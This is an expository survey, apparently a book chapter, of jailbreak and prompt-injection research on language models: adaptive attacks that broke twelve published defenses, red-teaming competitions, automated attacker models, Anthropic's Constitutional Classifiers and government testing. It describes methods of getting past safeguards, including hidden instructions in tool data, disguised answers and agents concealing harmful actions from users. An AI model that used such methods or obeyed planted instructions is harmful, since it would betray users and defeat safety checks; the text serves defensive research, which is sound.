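Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The designers of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had tested against fixed sets of old attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs that had small budgets and were not adapted to the defense.

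Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker. The gradient attacker computed which changes to a prompt would help the attack most, as attacks on image models do. The reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model that learned from a score after each try. The search attacker used a language model to revise the most promising attempts, for up to 800 queries. The human attackers were more than 500 people in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. The team matched each defense with the attackers it expected to work best. The table gives the automated results.

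| Family | Defense | What it does | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text and tells the model not to follow instructions in it | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Adds an optimized protective prompt | 98% |
| Training | Circuit breakers | Disrupts internal activations that lead to harmful answers | 100% |
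| Training | StruQ | Teaches the model to keep instructions apart from data | 100% |
| Training | Meta SecAlign | Trains the model against prompt injection | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Flag suspicious text with a separate classifier | 90%, 94%, 90% |
| Filter | PIGuard | Flags suspicious text with a separate classifier | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Checks whether an input stops a model from repeating a hidden key | over 80% |
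| Secret knowledge | MELON | Reruns the model on a different task and looks for repeated actions | 89% |

Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, the filters and MELON were tested with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model. The Data Sentinel figure is the model's accuracy on the attacker's task, which was about as high as without the defense. The circuit breaker result comes from HarmBench's harmful requests. It differs sharply from the original test on held-out attacks, in which circuit breakers had cut compliance by about 90%.

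### How much a static test set misses

The search attack ran on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark for assistants that use tools. The next table compares the search attack with AgentDojo's own static attack. The last column shows how much ordinary work each system could still do.

| System | Static attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Median queries to first success | Tasks completed |
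|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no added defense | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no added defense | 35% | 100% | 14 | 57% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |
| GPT-5 Mini, no added defense | 0% | 75% | 58 | 72% |

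Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with extra training. Its designers had reported a 2% success rate for the static attack, and Nasr and colleagues measured 5% when they repeated the test, compared with 35% for the original model. Under the search attack, the extra training lowered the success rate only from 100% to 96%, though it raised the median number of queries the attacker needed from 14 to 37.

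The static attack also fails to distinguish between systems that differ in robustness. It never succeeded against MELON, PIGuard or GPT-5 Mini, while the search attack's success rates against them ranged from 71% to 89%. PIGuard was the most resistant of the defenses added to Gemini, but the model completed only about half as many tasks with it.

Tests of MELON on Llama 3.3 70B partly separate what an attacker gains by persistence from what they gain by knowing the defense. The static attack succeeded 23% of the time. A search without knowledge of MELON reached 76%, and one with full knowledge of its design reached 95%. Most of the increase came from being able to try, see the result and try again. A developer who kept a defense's design secret would have little protection, and would lose only part of it if the design leaked.

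### Cost to a real attacker

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defense could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They gave their attackers ample computing power and sometimes more feedback than an outsider would get, such as a filter's confidence score. The benchmarks also differed, so the success rates can't be used to rank the twelve defenses. The team did not attack CaMeL and similar designs, which plan their actions before reading untrusted text. Attacks on those designs would certainly fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The results therefore apply to defenses that depend on a model or classifier recognizing or resisting a hostile instruction.

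Many of the breaks probably took little computation. In the search experiments, the median number of queries needed for a first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defense. Each query also required a strong model to write a candidate attack and another to grade it, so the number of queries understates the total computation.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, later estimated how much an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biology or hacking. Finding one that worked across all the domains cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000.

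Those prices are for an attacker with little skill, and FAR.AI found that expertise could increase the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models. The attacks recombined known techniques, and every weakness belonged to a known class with an existing defense. The high price for the two strongest models is therefore good evidence of protection against known types of attack, but it doesn't show what a new type would cost.

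### People compared with programs

In 2025 people were still better attackers than programs. Nasr and colleagues compared human attackers with an automated search on the 29 scenarios that both had attacked. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

That comparison favors the human attackers, because it counts several hundred people as a single attacker and gives the search only one run per scenario. Most human attempts failed. Against GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching, for example, only 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions worked. Three participants each tried all 29 scenarios alone. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

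By July 2026 a specialized program had a large lead over human attackers. OpenAI had trained GPT-Red, a language model that attacks other models, and tested it on a copy of a public competition with GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the program succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) compare average success rates in the accompanying paper, and the average human attack is much easier to beat than the best result from hundreds of people. They note that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

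### Public competitions

Competitions bring in many attackers with different ideas, which makes them one of the better substitutes for attacks that a designer didn't foresee. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces over about four weeks. Each model acted as an agent with tools and a policy it was supposed to follow. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 of them caused a policy violation. Every model failed at least once on every type of forbidden behavior.

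Instructions hidden in outside material succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for direct requests in the chat. Zou, Lin and colleagues then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models, two of which had not been in the competition. With one attack per behavior, the attacks succeeded on 20% to 60% of the behaviors, depending on the model. With ten, the rate was close to 100% for most models. More capable models were not reliably more robust, and giving a model more time to reason made little consistent difference.

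The next competition tested only hidden instructions. For an attack to succeed, the agent had to carry out the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, now also had to give the user no sign of it in its final message. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Comparing these rates with those from the first competition can't show progress, because the scenarios and the definition of success had changed.

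A 0.5% success rate can still be a serious weakness. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, an attacker with 200 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. The real attempts weren't independent, and participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios, so its weaknesses were concentrated in some tasks. Successes against every model kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate, and participants had not run out of working attacks when the competition ended.

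Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had beaten one model and tried them on others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3, one of the weakest models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A defender therefore learns much more from an attack that breaks a strong model than from one that breaks a weak model. One participant contributed a family of nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

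Participants knew exactly which action they had to trigger and could see the whole conversation, which real attackers usually can't. But participants had only one turn to influence the agent. Dziemian and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit for single-turn attacks.

### When human attacks become a static set

Gray Swan, the company that runs these competitions, now repeats them with new scenarios. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it held six rounds of the hidden-instruction competition between late 2025 and August 2026. New rounds are necessary because stored attacks quickly become less useful as tests. GPT-5.6 resisted all the human attacks saved from the first round. Recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude fail on fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from the competition.

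However, these results come from replaying old attacks, so the tests are static even though people designed the attacks adaptively. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the failure rates would stay low against a new adaptive attacker. The team at Google DeepMind built a group of 16 cooperating agents that shared notes and results and could make up to 320 queries in total per scenario. The table gives the share of 100 scenarios in which the target model resisted every attempt.

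| Target model | Gemini 3.7 Flash attacks, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 13% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 82% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 77% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 7% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon was by far the most robust of the seven models, but the strongest attacker still broke it in about a third of scenarios. The other six resisted in 10% of scenarios or fewer. Gemini 4 Argon's resistance fell from 87% to 66% when the attackers had about twice as many queries.

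These figures probably overstate the danger to users of a finished product. Kurakin and colleagues gave the attacker harmless goals unrelated to the user's task, such as logging a health reading during a tutoring request. They did this to measure whether a model ignores unauthorized instructions, separately from whether it recognizes harm. They also switched off the extra defenses that Google puts around its models.

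In a smaller test with those defenses on and with AgentDojo's malicious goals, a version of their attack that ran on GLM-5.3 broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios, and an existing open-source attack succeeded in 2. In the main test, the GLM-5.3 version had broken the same model in about 89% of scenarios. The smaller test allowed only 25 queries instead of 150, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the extra defenses.

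### Training on automated attacks

A program that finds attacks quickly can also supply training examples. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) described such a system for Atlas, a browser whose agent clicks and types for the user. OpenAI trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning and let it test each candidate attack on a simulated copy of the agent. When the attacker found a new class of successful injections, OpenAI trained the agent to resist them, strengthened the safeguards around it and sent the update to users.

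OpenAI says that the attacker found strategies absent from its human red-teaming and from outside reports. Finding such strategies before criminals do would help with the problem the 2021 paper raised. But the company didn't publish success rates from before and after the update or describe how much the new strategies differed from known ones. It also considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully" solved.

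Wallace and colleagues extended the same approach with GPT-Red, an attacker model they trained together with a varied group of defending models. GPT-Red earns a reward for a valid break, and a defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. As one side improves, the other faces harder examples. Mądry and colleagues trained image classifiers in much the same way, but their attacks were limited to a fixed set of allowed changes, while GPT-Red's training covers a wide range of tasks and places where an attacker could insert text or images.

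In early runs with one defender, GPT-Red's predecessors settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders with different strengths encouraged more varied attacks. The final training run used about as much computation as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a production model. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

OpenAI's headline result is that direct prompt injections written by GPT-Red, which arrive in the chat itself, succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol only 0.05% of the time. The model had trained on attacks from GPT-Red, so this measures robustness to a familiar attacker. Wallace and colleagues also made harder tests for instructions hidden in outside material. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out some datasets and the whole domain of agentic coding, in which a model works on software with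 many tools. Resistance in these tests ranged from above 50% to 89%.

The model therefore learned something that carries over to new tasks, but many attacks still got through. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because one concerns direct injections and the other hidden ones that researchers partly selected for strength. GPT-Red wrote the attacks in both, so even the harder tests leave out attackers with a different style. FAR.AI, an independent attacker, also found GPT-5.6 Sol strong, but it tested jailbreaks, not prompt injection.

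A model could also resist one attacker by refusing too many requests. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 did not become more likely to refuse legitimate requests and that its general abilities did not decline. Most image defenses did worse, since adversarial training usually lowered their accuracy on clean images by several points.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that, from one version to the next, robustness rose in some categories of harm and fell in others, and that sustained automated attacks could still break both models. It advises companies to repeat their tests in each category after every update, because a good result for the previous version may no longer hold.

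### Programs that work out the attack

In the studies so far, people designed the attack program and decided how to score its attempts. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether language models could do that work. A model receives the paper and code for an image defense and has to write a program that produces adversarial images. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of real defenses from 46 papers, plus 24 implementations from a self-study course, which are published defenses rewritten to be easy to analyze.

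In the first version of the paper, in March 2025, the best agent broke 21% of the real defenses. Another agent broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real defenses, so success on tidy exercises poorly predicted success on messy research code. In the later conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues report that a combination of their strongest agents broke 37% of the real defenses and 87% of the exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real defenses.

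These scores may overstate or understate what agents can do. Researchers had already published attacks on several of the defenses, so a model might have seen those attacks during training. In the first version, however, giving an agent the relevant attack paper barely helped it. Some implementations may also be weaker than the defense their designers intended, so breaking one doesn't prove that the original defense is broken. The models date from 2025, and agents have improved so much since then that 37% is a poor estimate of what they can do now.

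In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents started from a library of existing attack algorithms, wrote new ones and tested them within a fixed computing budget. Against an open model that screens for harmful content, the agents' best algorithms succeeded on up to 80% of new requests, while existing ones reached at most 50%. Other algorithms that the agents developed on unrelated models also worked against Meta SecAlign.

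*Claudini* proposes such automated research as the minimum standard for evaluating a defense. That would remove a common excuse for weak testing, since designers rarely have the time or incentive to attack their own work thoroughly. But passing such a test would still be weak evidence of robustness to new types of attack. The agents' algorithms need full access to the model, and the reported gains come from better searches for jailbreaks and prompt injections, both already well known.

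### Whether automation favors the defender

OpenAI argues for automated red-teaming on the grounds that a developer has advantages no outsider can match. A developer can read its model's private reasoning, use large amounts of computation, fix weaknesses before release, and keep its best attacker private, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red. In a test on ten data-theft tasks, GPT-Red and the ordinary GPT-5.5 did about equally well on the easy ones, but on the harder ones GPT-5.5 stopped making progress while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. Special training therefore gives the developer an advantage against the strongest defenses.

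*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a review of research needs, concludes that human and automated attackers can still consistently get past the safeguards of leading systems, but that developers have greatly increased the effort required.

A model's skill as an attacker seems to come largely from its general ability. The attacking agents in Kurakin and colleagues' experiment were ordinary models with no special training in attack. With the same defenses in both tests, Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted attacks in 82% of scenarios when the attacker was a copy of itself, but in only 31% when it was Gemini 4 Argon. A model that is safe enough at release can therefore become vulnerable once attackers can use a better one.

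Attackers who can't use the strongest models are currently at a disadvantage. With 150 queries, the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 broke Gemini 4 Argon in about 3% of scenarios, compared with 13% when Gemini 4 Argon attacked itself. But the same two models broke Gemini 3.6 Flash about 90% of the time. The disadvantage therefore does little to protect users of older or less well-defended systems.

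There is less evidence that automation finds new types of attack first than that it finds more attacks. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategies among those their search produced. OpenAI says an early version of GPT-Red found a new class of injections that imitate a model's own reasoning. These succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-Red may well have found the idea independently, but people had used it first. Zou, Lin and colleagues had already listed imitation reasoning among the common strategies in their spring 2025 competition.

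Even when automation produces no new types of attack, it shortens the time between discovering a weakness and training against it. That helps a developer most before release, when outsiders can't yet query the model. After release, attackers can search too, and they need only one weakness that the developer missed. To keep its lead, a developer has to continue attacking its deployed models and repeat the tests whenever a stronger attacker becomes available.

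## Deployed systems and the attack types that appeared after 2021

Automated attackers have mostly found new examples of known attacks, but people have also invented new kinds of attack since 2021. These new kinds are a test of the 2021 call that no benchmark author designed. One record of them is a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with editions from 2023 and 2025.

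### New attacks and the assumptions they broke

The 2023 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024) covers generative models and chatbots, including jailbreaks and prompt injection, alongside older subjects such as evasion and data poisoning. The 2025 edition (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) adds a section on the security of agents and also describes attackers who fine-tune a model to remove its refusals. The attacks predate these editions, because a taxonomy lists attacks only after researchers have recognized them.

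Someone who attacks an image classifier wants a wrong label, whereas someone who jailbreaks a chatbot wants a correct and useful answer. A jailbreak doesn't have to resemble an original input, so a limit on the size of the change makes no sense. The need for a useful answer still restricts the attacker, because a disguise that gets a request past a safeguard can also confuse the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without a disguise, 49% with one disguise and 32.3% with another. The difference between the two disguises suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

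Prompt injection broke the assumption, which holds for image classifiers, that the input is only data. An assistant has to follow instructions in some of the text it reads and ignore instructions in the rest. The attacker is also no longer the user.

Judging each input on its own became unsafe in long conversations, because an attack can be spread across turns that each look harmless. When developers improved models to accept very long prompts, they also made it practical for attackers to fill a prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests.

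Fine-tuning attacks broke the more basic assumption that the attacker can't change the model. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues gave tampering with a network's weights as an example of something a threat model has to rule out. Developers then published the weights of some models and sold fine-tuning as a service for others, which gave outsiders the access that threat models had usually ruled out.

An agent can do harm through its actions, such as forwarding a private file, even when its message to the user is ordinary. A filter for dangerous information may miss this, since sending a file isn't dangerous in itself. Designs such as CaMeL therefore control which actions untrusted text can cause.

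All the attacks in ImageNet-UA and MultiRobustBench alter a single picture, keep its label and leave the network's weights unchanged. They differ in how they change the picture, but not in the attacker's role, aim or access. Even a perfect score on both benchmarks would therefore have been little evidence of robustness to the attacks that chatbots and agents later faced. Held-out testing in general has this limit, because testers can only hold out attacks that fit the threat model they already have in mind.

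### Training a guard from written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are guard classifiers designed around the content to be blocked rather than a list of attacks. Sharma, Tong and colleagues designed them mainly to stop universal jailbreaks for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025).

They focus on universal jailbreaks because a dangerous project has many steps, and an untrained person would need reliable help with nearly all of them. In their simple model of this, each step succeeds 95% of the time with fully detailed answers and 50% of the time with answers half as detailed. Based on their most successful tester, they assume that an attacker facing the guard gets full answers for 60% of the steps and half-detailed ones for the rest, for an average success rate of 77% per step. Ten steps in a row then succeed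 about 60% of the time without the guard and 7% with it. The model leaves out retries of failed steps, which would help the attacker.

The "constitution" lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The chemistry version permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids content about acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes questions in each category and answers them. Programs translate and paraphrase this material and rewrite some of it in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also generates new attacks from descriptions of known techniques. Sharma and colleagues add harmless queries to limit false alarms. They train one classifier to judge the user's input and another to judge the model's output.

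This method's protection depends mostly on the list of forbidden content, which a company can edit before generating new training data, whereas protection in adversarial training depends on the set $S$ of attacks the defender chose. The method still depends partly on known attacks, because its training data includes jailbreak styles. It gives no protection against harms missing from the list.

The output classifier scores the answer after every token, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through. Its training uses the prediction

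$$p_T=(1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_T)+\omega\max_{t\le T}\sigma(z_t),$$

where $z_t$ is the classifier's raw score after $t$ tokens and $\sigma$ converts it to a probability of harm. Suppose the probabilities after three tokens are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3. At the start of training $\omega$ is 0, and the prediction is the latest value, 0.3. Later $\omega$ rises to 1, and the prediction is the highest value so far, 0.8. The second version matches real use, because the system has to stop at the first high score and can't take back text the user has already read. The first version makes the early stages of training more stable.

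Attackers need a harmful answer however they disguise the request, which is the argument for judging the output as well as for circuit breakers. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, output classifiers even did better on jailbreaks that used held-out techniques than on more familiar ones.

Sharma and colleagues offer two explanations for the good result on held-out jailbreaks. The first is that these techniques changed the prompts, so the answers weren't necessarily new to the output classifier. This supports the idea that the form of the attack matters less at the output, but the idea fails when the attacker gets the model to disguise its answer, which later turned out to be a weakness of the system. They also found that the held-out jailbreaks were more likely to impair the model, and they suspect that its poor answers looked more suspicious. If so, part of the good result came from weak attacks.

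### Early tests and the public challenge

For the first large test, Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants through the bug-bounty company HackerOne, and 183 actively participated. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) trying to find one strategy that would get the model to answer ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000.

None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Nine reports had that much detail on more than six questions. When Sharma and colleagues required the full detail of an unguarded model, no report had more than five such answers. One report had seemed to succeed completely, but only because a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

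This prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a real product. Anthropic had also selected the testers partly for their ethical judgment, which is sensible in a study of weapons knowledge but excludes the people the guard is meant to stop. Testers were paid for answers with half the detail of an unguarded model's, so they had less reason to look for stronger attacks. However, Anthropic helped them by describing the system and usually telling them which answers had passed.

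Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version from a smaller model, with a longer list of harmless content. It blocked more than 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, while the model alone blocked 14%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), that increase was not statistically significant. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

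The version that withstood thousands of hours of human attacks was too strict to use, and the practical version had been tested only against fixed attacks. Sharma and colleagues also chose the practical version's thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in their own jailbreak dataset, so the 95% figure is probably somewhat optimistic.

Human attackers tried again in a public challenge in February 2025. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours making more than 300,000 attempts to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case.

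Participants could use an automated grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and apply rapid response to new jailbreaks. Participants averaged nearly 900 exchanges each, and an ordinary user who did the same might well have lost their account.

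The challenge therefore measured the classifiers without the layers that surround them in a product. Anthropic's 2025 report on its deployed safeguards describes classifiers, bug bounties and rapid response as parts of one system. Public results rarely separate their effects, so nobody outside the company can tell how much protection account bans add. But not every later attack would take 3,700 hours, because someone who finds a universal jailbreak can share it, and others can use it until the company blocks it.

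### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues found that judging an answer on its own let disguised answers through. They replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This improved robustness but used 50% more compute than the earlier pair of classifiers, so they looked for ways to run the full check on fewer exchanges.

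In the final system, a linear probe checks all traffic. The probe is a very cheap classifier that reads activations the guarded model has already computed. It passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the system then combines their raw scores:

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

If the probe's score is 2 and the larger classifier's is −1, the combined score is 0.65. Combining them helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. In a test on stored jailbreaks, the pair did better than either alone and better than two separate classifiers together.

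The table compares four versions. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The last column counts attacks that got answers to all eight. The compute figures are relative to the earlier generation.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost | Real traffic refused | Attacks that answered all eight |
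|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier generation | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% | 1 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0 |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0 |

The clearest gain is lower cost. If the earlier generation still added about 24% to the cost of running a model, as the 2025 version did, the new one would add less than 1%.

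Refusals fell by less than the headline comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but their own measurement of the earlier generation was 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The two intermediate systems refused less often than the final one.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. The system had the lowest discovery rate of the four, but one discovery is very little evidence. At the earlier generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 discoveries on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. That calculation treats attempts as independent, which they aren't, so the real uncertainty is larger. The difference between the final system and the two classifiers in sequence could easily be due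 to chance. The bounty rules, the questions and the guarded model also changed between some of the tests.

The results also depended on who did the testing. No one in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for the two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the program did. Cunningham and colleagues report that this took substantial effort and automated tools. A zero in the last column means only that the bounty testers didn't find a universal jailbreak.

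### What the UK institute found

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests safeguards from several companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gave its first public account of two years of these tests. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but for certain models and kinds of misuse, its experts took longer and longer to find them.

*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute who also co-wrote NIST's 2025 edition, reported that the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months for some models. This increase of about 42-fold fits the roughly 40-fold improvement that UKTN (2025), a British technology news site, reported from the institute's work.

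Protection was very uneven. Davies reported that it took 5 hours to get help with biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. Developers have put much of their effort into biological and chemical weapons, and the difference suggests that this effort protects mainly those areas, as one would expect from classifiers that follow a list of forbidden content. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

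Scores on capability benchmarks explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks ($R^2=0.097$), and Davies attributed the gains in resistance to engineering investment. On ImageNet-UA, by contrast, better vision models had gained some robustness to held-out attacks without any special training. A more capable chatbot may understand a disguised request better, but that doesn't make it more likely to refuse.

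The institute's figure of seven hours, less than a working day for one expert, is the time that skilled specialists needed to succeed. It isn't directly comparable to the 3,700 hours of Anthropic's public challenge, which include the work of hundreds of people who failed. Both figures show that attacks now take more effort, but neither is an estimate that applies to every attacker.

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Expert hours become a less useful measure of robustness once a program can do much of the search. The attacker then mainly needs computing time and queries, and a company that notices unusual traffic may be able to interrupt the search. FAR.AI's later results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that the strongest defenses have improved further, at least against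 known techniques.

### Withdrawals, missing filters and a paused release

Claude Fable 5 also failed outside such tests. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, and withdrew it three days later to comply with a US government order. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, the order reportedly followed warnings that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak that gave access to hacking abilities the safeguards were supposed to block. Anthropic replied that no developer can currently make a model perfectly robust to jailbreaks, and that Fable's safeguards were substantially more effective than any deployed before. It restored access on July 1.

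Rules about hacking are harder to write than rules about chemical weapons. A company can forbid detailed help with making a nerve agent without inconveniencing many people, but security engineers need much of the same information as criminals. The reported jailbreak involved dual-use abilities of this sort. The details of the attack are not public, so it is impossible to tell whether it was a new type or a variation on a familiar one.

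In other cases the public learns of a gap in a company's defenses only when the company discloses it. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes Anthropic's August 2026 disclosure that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Tests of a classifier's accuracy can't reveal that it is off, just as they couldn't have revealed the software error in the early bounty program. Companies may have found other failures and kept them private, and there may be some that only attackers know about. The absence of a known universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

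By November 2026, Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay that set out voluntary safety measures and proposals for legislation (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

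This pause is separate from the six-week delay in training the next model, which Amodei announced in the same essay. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the delay was mainly meant to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment.

The pause on releases is more convincing than a general statement of concern because it gives up revenue. But the quoted passage doesn't specify which tests the classifiers failed, or whether the problem was new types of attack, known attacks or too many false alarms. It does show that more capable models need to be more robust. A jailbreak that takes an expert seven hours may be tolerable when the model's answers add little to what a search engine provides, but it is far too easy if the model can guide someone through a serious attack.
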